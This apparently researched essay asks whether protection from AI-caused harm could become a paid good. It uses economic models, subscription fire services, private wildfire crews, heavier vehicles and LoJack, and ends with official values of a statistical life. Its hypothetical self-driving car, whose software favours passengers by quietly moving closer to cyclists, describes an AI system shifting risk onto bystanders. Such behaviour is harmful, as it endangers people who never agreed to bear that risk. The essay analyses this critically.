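# Could protection from AI-caused harm become a purchasable good?

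## What would it mean to buy protection from AI-caused harm?

AI-caused harm is injury or loss that results from what an AI system does, fails to do, or is used to do. Examples include injuries to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, an illness that worsens after a chatbot gives bad advice, and a company's losses when criminals use AI tools to break into its network. People already buy protection from older dangers, such as burglar alarms, sturdier cars and insurance. Some may now be able to buy protection from AI-caused harm too, and the effect on everyone else depends on what they buy.

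When a self-driving car is between a lorry and a cyclist, its software might keep it slightly further from the lorry, and so slightly closer to the cyclist, because a crash with the lorry would be more dangerous for the passengers. This changes the risk very little on any one trip, but over many millions of trips it could mean that fewer passengers and more cyclists die.

That example is imaginary, but Shen and colleagues (2026) provide a real one in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. They sent ChatGPT messages like those a person with psychosis might write. Clinicians rated the paid default version's answers better than the free version's, though every version did badly.

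In computer security, protection can mean early access to an AI model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that could find software flaws, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. About 150 more organisations were to join in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

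Someone who subscribes to a better chatbot gets a safer product. A car that protects its passengers by putting other people at greater risk is an example of harm shifting. An organisation with early access to security findings can close its gaps while others still have theirs open, and if the findings are never shared outside the group that receives them, the advantage is exclusive as well as early. Money can also buy compensation, usually through an insurance policy that pays out after a crash, bad advice or a break-in but doesn't prevent them.

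The difference had a price only in the chatbot's case. Anthropic chose organisations for early access because their failure would hurt many others, rather than auctioning places, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits (Quartz, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. The programme is evidence that a company can hand out early defence selectively, but not that any company will sell it to the highest bidder.

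### The chance of a loss and its size

Economists typically divide the precautions a buyer of safety can take into two kinds, following *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972). Self-protection lowers the chance of a loss, while self-insurance lowers its size and need not involve an insurance policy. In a car, a collision-avoidance system is self-protection and an airbag is self-insurance. For a company worried about hackers, repairing a security flaw makes a break-in less likely, and keeping backups reduces the damage if one happens.

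Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, sets out the basic model of self-protection. A person has wealth *w* and might lose an amount *L*. Spending *e* on precautions brings the probability of the loss down to *p(e)*. The person chooses the level of spending that makes this sum as large as possible:

*p(e) · u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) · u(w − e)*

The function *u* converts money into wellbeing. The left-hand term applies if the loss happens and is weighted by the probability of that loss. The right-hand term applies if the loss doesn't happen. The person pays *e* either way. Spending on self-insurance reduces the loss *L* without changing its probability *p*.

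An ordinary insurance policy does not directly change the probability of harm or the damage it does. It moves money from good outcomes to bad ones, which helps more after a theft than after a death. Although it pays out only after the harm, it can also affect how much harm occurs by changing how careful people are. Ehrlich and Becker, as quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, expected insurance usually to discourage self-protection when the premium does not depend on it, because insured people have less to lose. If the insurer can observe precautions and lower the premium for them, insurance may instead encourage care.

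### What happens to people who do not pay

The model has only one person in it, so it can't show how a purchase affects others. For that, we use the non-payer test, which is whether one person's purchase lowers, raises or doesn't change a non-payer's risk, compared with a world in which nobody made the purchase. Risk here includes both the chance of a harm and its severity, since a precaution can leave the number of accidents unchanged but make them worse for somebody else. Some non-payers are bystanders, people like the cyclist who are exposed to an AI system's risks but don't own it, use it or pay for it. Someone on the free version of a chatbot is a non-payer but not a bystander, because they use the product.

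Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, built a model in which all three answers are possible. Each target's probability of loss depends on its own spending and on everyone else's. The attackers divide a fixed budget so that the last dollar spent on each target is equally effective. When one target visibly fortifies itself, a dollar spent attacking it achieves less, so the attackers move some of their effort to the others, which lowers the fortified target's risk and raises the risk to the rest.

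When protection is hidden, attackers who know only the average level of defence cannot steer around the defended targets. If protection also makes attacking less worthwhile overall, they may attack less, which lowers everyone's risk. The standard example is Lojack, a concealed device for tracking stolen cars. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) contrasts it with visible measures such as deadbolt locks, which may send burglars to the house next door.

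In an invented example, two neighbouring firms each face a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing £1 million to hackers, and one of them can buy a defence that halves its own chance. Ignoring any dislike of risk, the defence is worth £10,000 a year to that firm, which will buy it at any price below that. If the hackers simply move next door and the neighbour's chance rises to 3 per cent, the neighbour loses exactly what the buyer gains, and the two together are worse off by the price of the defence. If the defence instead discourages the hackers and the neighbour's chance falls to 1.5 per cent, the two firms together gain £15,000 a year before the price of the defence, but at £12,000 neither will buy it alone.

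Shogren and Crocker (1991), in *Cooperative and noncooperative protection against transferable and filterable externalities*, found the same pattern for environmental harms. People acting separately buy too much protection when it passes the harm to someone else and too little when it filters or dilutes the harm. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) similarly found that, when risks spread by contamination, people spend too little on precautions that also protect their neighbours. Economists use "externality", or more plainly "spillover", for any effect, good or bad, that one person's protection has on people who did not buy it.

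The car fails the test in the simplest way, because the space its passengers gain on one side comes directly from the cyclist's, without any attacker having to change plans. With the chatbot, one person's subscription leaves the free user's risk about the same, at least at first. Over time, that risk could fall if subscription income pays for improvements that later reach everyone, or rise if the company neglects the free version to make the paid one look better.

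It is harder to say whether one organisation's security protects others. If an organisation with early access repairs software that thousands of others run, their risk falls once they install the repair. If it fixes only its own private systems, the others gain nothing, and attackers may target them instead. It is doubtful how far the terrorism model applies to hackers, though, because it assumes that attackers have to choose between targets. Cheap AI tools might let them try every target at once, in which case one firm's defences would divert very few attacks to others.

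Lakdawalla and Zanjani concluded that where self-protection pushes danger onto others, a government might do well to subsidise insurance. People who expect compensation spend less on protecting themselves, so they may push less danger onto others.

### Public, club and private goods

Whether a seller can charge for protection depends on two properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a grain of rice. It is excludable if the provider can keep people from using it. Private goods are both rival and excludable. Public goods, such as national defence, are neither. Club goods, such as a film in a half-empty cinema, are excludable but not rival.

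An insurance payout is a private good. So is the extra room between the passengers and the lorry, in the sense that giving the passengers ten more centimetres leaves the cyclist with ten fewer. But unlike the seller of an ordinary private good, the cyclist never agreed to give up that space.

The better chatbot looks more like a club good. Once a company has trained a model to answer a person in crisis well, serving one more user takes little away from the rest, and a subscription keeps non-members out. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, calls such goods "artificially scarce". That label fits only if the safer behaviour is cheap to copy. If the paid version does better because each reply uses more computing power, the scarcity is real and the product is closer to a private good. The two cases need different responses because extending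 a cheap safeguard to free users costs the company far less than giving them all the expensive model.

A security finding can pass through several of these categories. It is a club good while only selected organisations have it, and close to a public good once a repair to widely used software goes out to everyone. Between those stages, specialists have to check and repair the flaw, and a specialist who spends the day on one organisation's code cannot spend it on another's. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by May 2026 more than ten thousand serious flaws had been found and progress was limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. An organisation could therefore pay to have its code checked and repaired sooner, even where the finding itself is free.

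Law and technology can change whether a good is available to everyone or only to some people. James Buchanan, the economist who set out the theory of clubs in 1965, wrote that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness", a line that opens Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023). Anyone with a receiver could listen to radio broadcasts until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid. AI could change protection in a similar way. A lower speed limit protects everyone on the road, but AI software that makes a separate decision in each situation could take more care around some people than others, if it can recognise them and its maker wants it to.

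### Ranking people and selling unequal products

A provider can make some people safer than others by design or without thinking about it. The clearest way to do it by design is to weight people's risks differently in a cost function, the formula a system uses to score its possible actions. Suppose that, for every hundred million trips, a car in the middle of its lane would kill 4 passengers and 4 cyclists, while a car nearer the cyclist would kill 3 passengers and 6 cyclists. With equal weights the scores are 8 and 9, and the car stays in the middle because that score is lower. If each passenger counts three times as much as a cyclist, the scores become 16 and 15, and the car moves over. Any passenger weight more than twice the cyclist's has this effect, and total deaths rise from 8 to 9. A designer might choose such weights directly or borrow them from official figures such as the value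 of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut.

Even without a weight of that kind, the free chatbot can be worse because the company puts its stronger model behind a subscription. This is still tiered protection, in which people who pay more, or who are insured, get more safety from the same provider. It may also do the most harm to those with the greatest need. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a summary of the study by Shen and colleagues, points out that people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the economically disadvantaged, who are presumably also less likely to subscribe.

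Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. A car might keep a longer distance behind heavy vehicles because crashes with them do more damage. It would then hit small cars somewhat more often, and if poorer people tend to drive small cars, they would bear more of the risk even though the software never considers income. Anthropic chose its partners deliberately, but it ranked organisations by how many people depended on them, not by what they would pay. An inequality can also start by accident and become deliberate. A deployer, the company or body that puts an AI system into use and is responsible for it, may discover a safety gap it never intended, then keep it because the gap helps sell subscriptions.

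The distinction also affects how investigators look for proof. They may find a deliberate weight in the source code or design documents. A system that learned its behaviour from examples may contain no such number, in which case they have to test it in matched situations to see whom it protects. To find unequal quality, they have to compare the products themselves, and the results can quickly go out of date. At least two newer versions of ChatGPT had come out by the time the chatbot study appeared in March 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

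### Harms that strike everyone at once

Nobody could sell complete protection from every AI-caused harm. CORE Econ describes "public bads", harms such as air pollution that affect many people together. A public bad is excludable if a person can be shielded from it, as polio became once there was a vaccine. An engineered disease that spread before anybody had a vaccine would not be excludable, and neither would a failure of AI-run systems that cut off power, food and payments across a continent. A wealthy person might buy a generator or a remote house and stay safe for some weeks. Insurance would do little, because it uses money collected from many people to pay the few who suffer a loss, and in these cases nearly everyone would be claiming.

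That leaves prevention as the protection worth buying, but prevention is a public good, so people can benefit from it without paying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob and Sally each value a public good at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost equally, each gains 25. If one pays alone, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the good is not provided. If Sally were rich enough to value it at 200, she would gain by paying the full cost herself, and Bob would be as safe as she was.

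## Where protection is already sold, what happens to those who do not buy it?

Bob could benefit from Sally's spending because nobody could exclude him. Firefighters can exclude people who haven't paid by letting their houses burn, and in Tennessee they have done so.

### Leaving non-payers out

Rural Obion County, Tennessee, had no county-wide fire service in 2010. The city of South Fulton covered households outside its limits for $75 a year, and Gene Cranick forgot to pay. On 29 September, Cranick's grandson was burning rubbish near the family home when the fire got out of control. According to MSNBC's *No pay, no spray* (2010), the family rang the emergency number, learned they were not on the list, and offered to pay whatever it took. Firefighters came only to protect the neighbouring property, whose owner had paid. They sprayed the fence line while the Cranicks' home burned down, and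 the family lost everything in it, including three dogs and a cat.

South Fulton's mayor, David Crocker, argued that if people could pay on the spot, only those whose homes were on fire would pay. That is a good reason to refuse $75 from someone whose house is already burning, since the service depends on fees from the many households that never have a fire. It is a weaker reason to refuse Cranick, who offered more. A charge that covered the cost of the call would not have left the service short of money, and a high charge would still have given people a reason to subscribe.

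The city was slow to accept this. Three weeks after the fire, Time's *Tennessee County Expands Its Pay Firefighting Policy* (2010) described residents and firefighters arguing in a courtroom over plans to extend the subscription scheme. Firehouse's *Tennessee Fire Department Watches House Burn, Again* (2011) reported that Vicky Bell's home burned down in December 2011 while South Fulton's firefighters watched. In March 2012 the city's commissioners voted, three to two, to answer every call and charge non-subscribers $3,500. One of the three who voted in favor told WKMS, in *South Fulton Adopts New Fire Subscription Service* (2012), that the new system was "still punitive enough to non paying subscribers".

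This arrangement may be less punitive than it looks. Someone who cares only about average cost should subscribe if their yearly chance of a fire is above about 2 per cent, which is the $75 fee divided by the $3,500 charge. People with a lower risk would subscribe only because they dread a large bill. Blount County, also in Tennessee, has a similar arrangement, with a fee of $110 a year and a charge of $2,200 a call for those who don't pay it, plus $1,100 an hour after the first two hours. Services funded mainly by subscriptions are rare even in that state, making up 21 of its 731 fire departments, according to the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Fire Service in Tennessee*.

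The neighbour's subscription did Cranick no harm under the non-payer test, which measures how one person's purchase changes another's risk. Without subscribers, there might have been no fire engine for that area. But once the crew was at the fence with a working hose, saving the house would have cost the city very little, and the city refused in order to keep other people paying.

### The story about London's insurance brigades

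After the Great Fire of 1666, London's new insurance companies hired their own firemen and fixed metal plaques, called fire marks, to the houses they insured. London Fire Brigade's *Early fire brigades*, a history on its website, finds plenty of evidence that insurers ordered these men to attend every fire they came across, on pain of dismissal. It finds "little real evidence" for the popular story, a much older version of the Cranick fire, that they left if a house had no plaque or a rival's. The brigade's account has changed since 2004, when a guide at the London Fire Brigade Museum was still telling visitors that story, according to Carlson (2005), in *The Economics of Fire Protection*.

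The insurers had a selfish reason to pay for putting out fires in uninsured houses. When a parliamentary committee asked about it in 1862, John Drummond, who managed one of the largest companies, replied that "it is our interest to put out every fire", because an uninsured house could set fire to an insured one next door. Carlson adds that helping the poor was good for a company's reputation.

Carlson was writing for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a think tank that favours private provision, so a second opinion is useful. Sillitoe (2022), in *Did Insurance Fire Brigades let uninsured buildings burn?*, reviewed the published evidence and also found that companies told their men to fight all fires. In the 1690s Daniel Defoe described them working hard "whether in houses insured or not insured". But the men may not always have followed these orders. From 1707 the law rewarded the first three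 engines to reach a fire, so crews raced each other and then fought over too little water. A writer in an 1840 magazine recalled that firemen in earlier times often "would decline to exert themselves" for a building their own office had not insured. Sillitoe thinks some refusals probably happened in the early eighteenth century, but the direct evidence is thin.

There is firmer evidence that the companies would have put insured buildings first if two had burned at once. When the Houses of Parliament caught fire in 1834, the insurers' joint brigade fought it even though the buildings were uninsured. The companies then warned the government that if an insured property had needed the engines that night, they would have had to leave Westminster Hall to burn too. The brigades also carried no ladders, because their priority was the property the companies insured rather than people. In 1828 a charity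 began providing ladders on street corners for rescues.

Protecting everyone eventually became too expensive for London's insurers. By the 1860s, insurance covered only about a third of the city's insurable property, so policyholders were paying for the safety of everyone else. The insurers helped people without policies but could not make them pay, whereas South Fulton had kept its subscribers by refusing to help others. The joint brigade's yearly cost rose from £7,988 in 1833 to £26,005 in 1865. After a warehouse fire in Tooley Street cost the insurers more than £2 million in 1861, they asked the government to take over, and a public brigade did so in 1866.

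### Insurers' wildfire crews

Insurers in the western United States are again sending out fire crews. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, public firefighters went wherever they were needed, while crews from Wildfire Defense Systems, a Montana company that works for insurers, went to particular addresses. The company serves people whose policies include its protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As wildfires rage, private firefighters join the fight for the fortunate few* (2025). A news report quoted in The Dangerous Economist's *As fires become more frequent and expensive, some insurers pay* (2025) describes crews carrying maps of their clients' homes and driving past other homes.

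Homeowners who are not very rich can also get these crews through their insurance. CalMatters (2025) found that State Farm, the largest home insurer in the area of the fires, has contracted with such companies, and that insurers typically include the service in the ordinary premium. The insurer identifies the insured homes most at risk, and the crew tries to reach them before the fire does. Workers close windows, clear gutters, move woodpiles and sometimes coat a wall with protective gel, then leave, usually within an hour. One visit can cost about $1,000.

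Wildfire Defense Systems reports a 99 per cent success rate when it arrives in time to prepare a building. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar homes survived without a visit. It also leaves out homes that crews could not reach, which may have been in the most danger. Owners of the homes it visited may also have taken more precautions than their neighbours, since some companies of this kind advise insurers' customers on fireproofing outside the fire season. Those precautions alone could make a difference. *New Findings Show Home Hardening and Zone Zero Mitigation Were Key* (California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force, 2025) describes an insurance-industry study of more than 250 properties after the Los Angeles fires, which found that homes with several fire-resistant features were much more likely to escape damage.

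Michael Wara, who directs a climate and energy policy programme at Stanford, thinks the insurers' own spending is better evidence, because they lose money if the crews are useless. But a $1,000 visit to a house that would cost $1 million to replace pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the house by just a tenth of a percentage point. The insurers' spending therefore suggests that the crews do some good, but gives little indication of how much.

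Private firefighting could help or harm neighbours who don't buy it. Burning houses throw out embers, so saving one may save others. According to Arango and Kamin (2025), Kim Kardashian, whose family hired a private crew during a 2018 wildfire, said that it had also protected neighbours' homes. But private crews can also get in the way of public ones. The lawmaker who wrote a 2018 California law on private firefighters told CalMatters that some had entered evacuation zones without permission and needed rescuing, which put public crews at risk. The law requires private crews to report to the local commander and leave when told to.

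The angriest dispute was about private crews' use of public hydrants. Some hydrants in Pacific Palisades ran dry in January 2025, and Isaac Bryan, a state assembly member, said private crews drawing on them could have contributed, according to the Water Education Foundation's *California bill would ban private firefighters from using hydrants, cites public good*. The 2018 law had not forbidden crews from using hydrants. Both the companies and Cal Fire, the state fire department, said private crews usually bring their own water or use a homeowner's supply. *Fire protection* (2025), an analysis of Bryan's bill by the California Senate Committee on Natural Resources and Water, mentioned reports of crews "supposedly hooking up to public water systems" without confirming them.

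Even if private crews used the hydrants, they are unlikely to have emptied them. CalEPA's *Palisades Fire and Water Supply Analysis* (2025), written by six state agencies, attributed the dry hydrants to the limits of the pipes and pumps. The main line into the area was carrying 37,000 gallons a minute, four times its normal flow and the most it could carry. Firefighters were using much of that water, and more was leaking from the broken plumbing of destroyed houses. A crew filling a 500-gallon tank once would use less than a second of the main line's flow. A crew that stayed connected to a hydrant would use far more and might affect the supply on a single street, though any crew that saved a house would also have prevented another leak.

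Bryan's bill became law on 10 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cal OES (2025), the governor's emergency office. As the Senate committee described it in July, the bill required that office to bar private crews from public water sources unless the officials in charge of the fire approved and the equipment had a device to stop water flowing back into the system. People can still buy extra protection under the rule, but the public service can decide whether they may use a shared supply that may be running short.

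### Moving the danger to someone else

A crew that drives past a house does not change the danger there, but a heavy car can increase the danger to other people. Suppose two cars collide head-on at a combined speed of 60 miles an hour and lock together. If each weighs 3,000 pounds, each changes speed by 30 miles an hour. If one weighs 4,000 pounds instead, its speed changes by about 26 miles an hour and the lighter car's by about 34. The two changes always add up to 60, so any reduction for the heavier car means an equal increase for the lighter one. Because the risk of death rises faster than the change in speed, the added risk to people in the lighter car is greater than the reduction in risk for those in the heavier car.

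The driver of the lighter car can respond by buying a 4,000-pound car as well. In a crash between them, each car's speed then changes by 30 miles an hour again. Each driver has paid for an extra thousand pounds of metal and is no safer in that crash than before either bought a heavier car, though either would have been worse off keeping a lighter car while the other drove a heavier one. The usual name for this problem, an "arms race", comes from White (2004), *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*.

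White compared how large vehicles affect their own occupants with how they affect everyone else, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The vehicles were "light trucks", an American category that covers pickups, minivans and sport utility vehicles. For every million light trucks that replaced ordinary cars, between 34 and 93 more people outside the trucks died each year. *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* values those lives at $242 million to $652 million, or roughly $240 to $650 a year for each light truck.

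White estimated that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoided, others suffered at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes. iTulip's *From the Battlefield to the Soccer Field* reports the same ratio from White's 2005 lecture at Berkeley, along with his warning that the data needed more detail on seat belts, drink-driving and drivers' ages. If younger or more reckless drivers prefer pickups, for example, some of the deaths are due to the drivers and not the trucks. The ratio also depends on the analysis, and a 2002 version of White's paper put it at about 2.5 to 1. Both versions find that others lose more than the buyers gain, and the earlier one argues that no existing traffic law or institution makes drivers take that loss into account.

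In *Pounds that Kill* (2014), Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer used police records of 4.8 million collisions in eight states to estimate how much likelier people were to die when the vehicle that hit them was heavier. *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, a National Bureau of Economic Research account of an earlier version of the paper, puts the increase at 47 per cent for every extra 1,000 pounds. The average chance of a death was 0.19 per cent per collision, so a 47 per cent increase means about 28 deaths in every 10,000 collisions instead of 19. Because the study covers only collisions that happened, this figure doesn't show whether heavier vehicles also crash more or less often.

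American vehicles have kept growing. Light trucks rose from 20 per cent of vehicles produced in 1975 to 75 per cent, and the average car gained about 1,000 pounds over 30 years, according to Streetsblog USA's *Six Reasons Why SUVs and Pick-Ups Are So Deadly* (2024). Anderson and Auffhammer linked the same difference in weight to a 47 per cent higher risk. People who still drive small old cars, including those who can't afford to replace them, have therefore become less safe without doing anything. Cyclists and pedestrians can't buy the protection of extra weight.

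### Protecting people who did not pay

LoJack is a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Thieves can't see which cars have it, so it doesn't make them less likely to choose a particular car that does. If it reduces thefts in a city, people without it benefit from the reduction as much as people with it.

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt tested this in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986, in South Florida in 1988 and in ten more markets by the end of 1994, so some places had it while others did not. Car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35 per cent in Newark and by almost 20 per cent in the Los Angeles area, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. These before-and-after figures may partly reflect other causes, such as better policing. But Ayres and Levitt found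 that LoJack's arrival made no appreciable difference to other crimes, which better policing would probably have reduced too.

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt estimated that, in high-crime areas, each additional LoJack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars, brought society 15 times what it cost, and that the people who installed it got less than a tenth of the benefit. On those figures, $100 spent on trackers would produce about $1,500 of benefit, of which the buyers would keep less than $150. That might just persuade a careful owner to buy one, but not somebody whose insurance already covers theft, since much of the buyer's share would go to the insurer. Far fewer people therefore buy trackers than would be best for the city, and a subsidy or insurance discount could make up some of the difference.

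A visible alarm, by contrast, mostly benefits its owner. A flashing light on the dashboard deters thieves from that car, but they may take the next one instead. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* measured only LoJack, a hidden transmitter, so it does not show how often this happens. Some thieves presumably give up. Still, a buyer who cares only about their own car should prefer the light to the hidden transmitter, so companies that sell alarms have good reason to make them easy to see.

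A seller could make LoJack more like the flashing light by putting a sticker in the window or announcing that every car of a certain model had LoJack. Thieves would then know which cars to avoid. The device would trace stolen cars just as well as before, but the owners of other cars would lose much of their free protection, and their cars might become the preferred targets.

### What decides who gains and who loses

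The visibility of protection matters mainly when somebody is choosing a victim. A burglar can look for an alarm before choosing a house, but a fire mark on a house does not affect where a fire spreads, and a heavy car does the same damage whether or not the other driver saw it coming. Visibility should therefore matter for AI products that guard against fraud, theft and hacking, and much less for those that prevent accidents or bad advice.

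A hypothetical phone service could use an AI system to answer suspected scam calls in the customer's voice and keep the scammer talking for half an hour. If scammers can't tell which numbers have the service, any call might waste their time, and some will stop calling. People without the service would then benefit too, much as car owners without LoJack did. If the system begins by announcing that it is an AI, the scammer will hang up and call somebody else. The customer might prefer that version, since the calls would stop sooner.

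What happens to people without protection also depends on how a threat moves from one target to another. A thief deterred from one car may steal another, so protecting the first can endanger the second, whereas protecting a building from fire makes its neighbours safer because fire spreads. Hackers may skip a well-defended company in favour of a weaker one, but they may then use the weaker company's connections to reach its customers and suppliers. A company that sells AI-based security to some of those customers and suppliers therefore has part of the London insurers' reason to help those who do not buy it.

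A chatbot company has less of this reason to protect people who do not pay, because dangerous medical advice given to a free user rarely harms subscribers. The company can also check before every answer whether the user has paid, far more easily than South Fulton's firefighters could check their list. A paid chatbot that handles emergencies better than the free one is therefore most like the subscription fire service. If the better answers come from a safeguard that would cost little to copy, keeping it from free users resembles firefighters standing by with a working hose while a nonsubscriber's house burns.

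A self-driving car that protected its passengers by passing closer to cyclists would shift risk onto others, as heavy vehicles do, though it would in some ways be harder to deal with. Anyone can weigh a car, and a government could tax it by the pound, but a preference in software may be invisible to the cyclist, the regulator and even the owner. The company could also add or remove that preference overnight in every car it had sold, whereas American cars took decades to gain their extra thousand pounds.

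Paid protection that leaves non-buyers unaffected can start to harm them when capacity runs short. Suppose an AI health service passes its most worrying cases to human doctors and puts subscribers at the front of the queue. This makes no difference to free users while there are enough doctors for everybody, but when there are too few, each subscriber who moves ahead makes somebody else wait longer, and in an emergency the wait can do harm. The London insurers made the same point about their fire engines in 1834.

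Capacity that is ample on most days may also run out when people need it most, as the water did in Pacific Palisades. A company might pay an AI security firm a monthly fee for priority access to its specialists. Other companies can still get help in a quiet month, but when attackers break into thousands of companies in the same week, the specialists will be busy with those that paid, and the rest will have to wait.

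## Why do official values of a life disagree, and what if a machine used them?

A company deciding how much to spend on the safety of people who don't pay needs some idea of what that safety is worth. Governments have the same problem when they decide whether to straighten a dangerous road or tighten a pollution limit. Many use an official value of a statistical life (VSL), which a company could copy into the cost function of a car or delivery robot.

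### From small risks to the value of a life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million.

The figure makes sense only for small risks spread over many people. In its guidance page *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency warns that the figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency has proposed calling it the "value of mortality risk reduction", because the older name can sound like a demand to choose between money and life.

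Economists mostly work out these amounts from wages. If roofers earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers on the ground, and face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work each year, they accept the danger at a rate of $10 million per death. Researchers compare large numbers of workers and try to separate the effect of danger on pay from those of education, region and other factors. Such estimates are the main basis for American policy, according to Viscusi's *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*.

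The method assumes that roofers know the risk and could have taken a safer job. Some of their extra pay may also be for working in the heat, which would make the estimate too high. But people who are especially afraid of falling don't become roofers, so roofers' wages may understate the pay everyone else would want for taking the same risk. Wages also provide no direct evidence about children or retired people. Viscusi adds that bias in which estimates researchers select could distort the policies based on them.

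The alternative is to ask people what they would pay. A survey can cover both old and young people, and deaths from cancer as well as accidents, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. People also find tiny probabilities hard to think about. They should be willing to pay roughly twice as much to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000 as a risk of 1 in 10,000, yet many give almost the same answer for both. If someone offers $1,000 in each case, the larger risk implies a VSL of $5 million and the smaller one implies $10 million.

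Official figures can also rest on old research. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023), in *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, report that the EPA's figure comes from 17 wage studies and five surveys from between 1974 and 1991, and think newer work is good enough to replace it. Newer work would still leave plenty of room for argument. *Value of Statistical Life*, which pools seven earlier reviews of the evidence, estimates $8.0 million, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million, so an official could cite respectable research for a figure near either end.

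### The official figures

The American figures below come from the EPA's guidance page, the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has since updated, and the Department of Health and Human Services' values in Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026). The British figure comes from a minister's answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2002). India's is an academic estimate. Viscusi and Masterman's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) scaled an American figure to other countries' incomes.

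| Where it applies | Value of preventing one death | Price year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport | $14.2 million | 2025 | US Department of Transportation |
| US health rules | $14.1 million | 2025 | Kearsley |
| US environmental rules | $7.4 million | 2006 | EPA |
| UK road and rail | £1.14 million | 2000 | Hansard |
| India (not official) | about $0.3 million | 2015 | Viscusi and Masterman |

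The American agencies' figures are closer than they look, because the EPA's is in 2006 dollars. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) puts it at roughly $11.7 million in today's dollars. The health department also publishes a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million, a range much wider than the gap between its main figure and those of the other two agencies.

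The gap between the United States and Britain is harder to explain. By 2018 the British value for preventing a fatal road accident was about £2 million, according to a reader's letter to a transport magazine, *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society* (Francis, 2018). The Department for Transport's *Valuation of road accidents and casualties* gives a lower value for a single death. Even £2 million was about $2.7 million at the time, while the American transport department was using $10.5 million. British incomes were lower than American ones, but by much less than a factor of four.

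Much of the remaining difference probably comes from method. The British figure combines lost output, medical costs and an amount for pain, grief and lost enjoyment of life, the last based on people's willingness to pay. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* notes that the government has not changed its method for estimating willingness to pay since 1997, or lost output since 1993. The American departments rely much more on wages.

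One government can also use several values at once. The British Treasury values a quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health) at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, according to a minister's answer in HM Treasury's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). NICE (2026), the body that assesses medicines for the National Health Service, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000. NICE's threshold is lower because the health service has a limited budget, so money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care, and the threshold has to reflect what that care could achieve. A programmer looking for "the" British value of a year of life could take either number, though the Treasury's is at least twice NICE's.

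### Richer people, higher values

People with more money can pay more for safety. Economists measure this effect with the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL). An elasticity of 1 means that a 10 per cent rise in income raises the VSL by 10 per cent. Viscusi and Masterman found elasticities of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 elsewhere. Starting from an American VSL of $9.6 million and using an elasticity of 1, they estimated an average VSL of $6.4 million in high-income countries and $107,000 in low-income ones.

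Estimates for poor countries rely heavily on this sort of scaling, because few researchers have measured what people there would pay. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) offer interim values to use until the World Health Organization updates its methods, and call for more research in low- and middle-income countries. They say analysts must also show how benefits and costs fall on different groups, because the values depend on income.

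American agencies adjust the VSL as incomes grow over time, but not for differences in income between people. The health department's VSL rises from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035, before inflation, because Kearsley assumes that earnings will grow and the VSL will grow in proportion. But a banker and a cleaner who die in the same year count equally. The EPA tells its analysts to use one figure regardless of the income or age of the people at risk.

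In 1995, governments openly tried to compare the value of lives in rich and poor countries, and the attempt led to a dispute. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, was finishing its second major report. A chapter on the costs of climate change drew on studies that valued a death in a rich country at $1.5 million and one in a poor country at a tenth of that or less. By those figures, one death in Germany could outweigh ten in Bangladesh. Campaigners led by Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute and the Indian government objected to the calculation. Government delegates approved a summary saying there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives across countries. The chapter's economists, led by David Pearce, refused to change the chapter.

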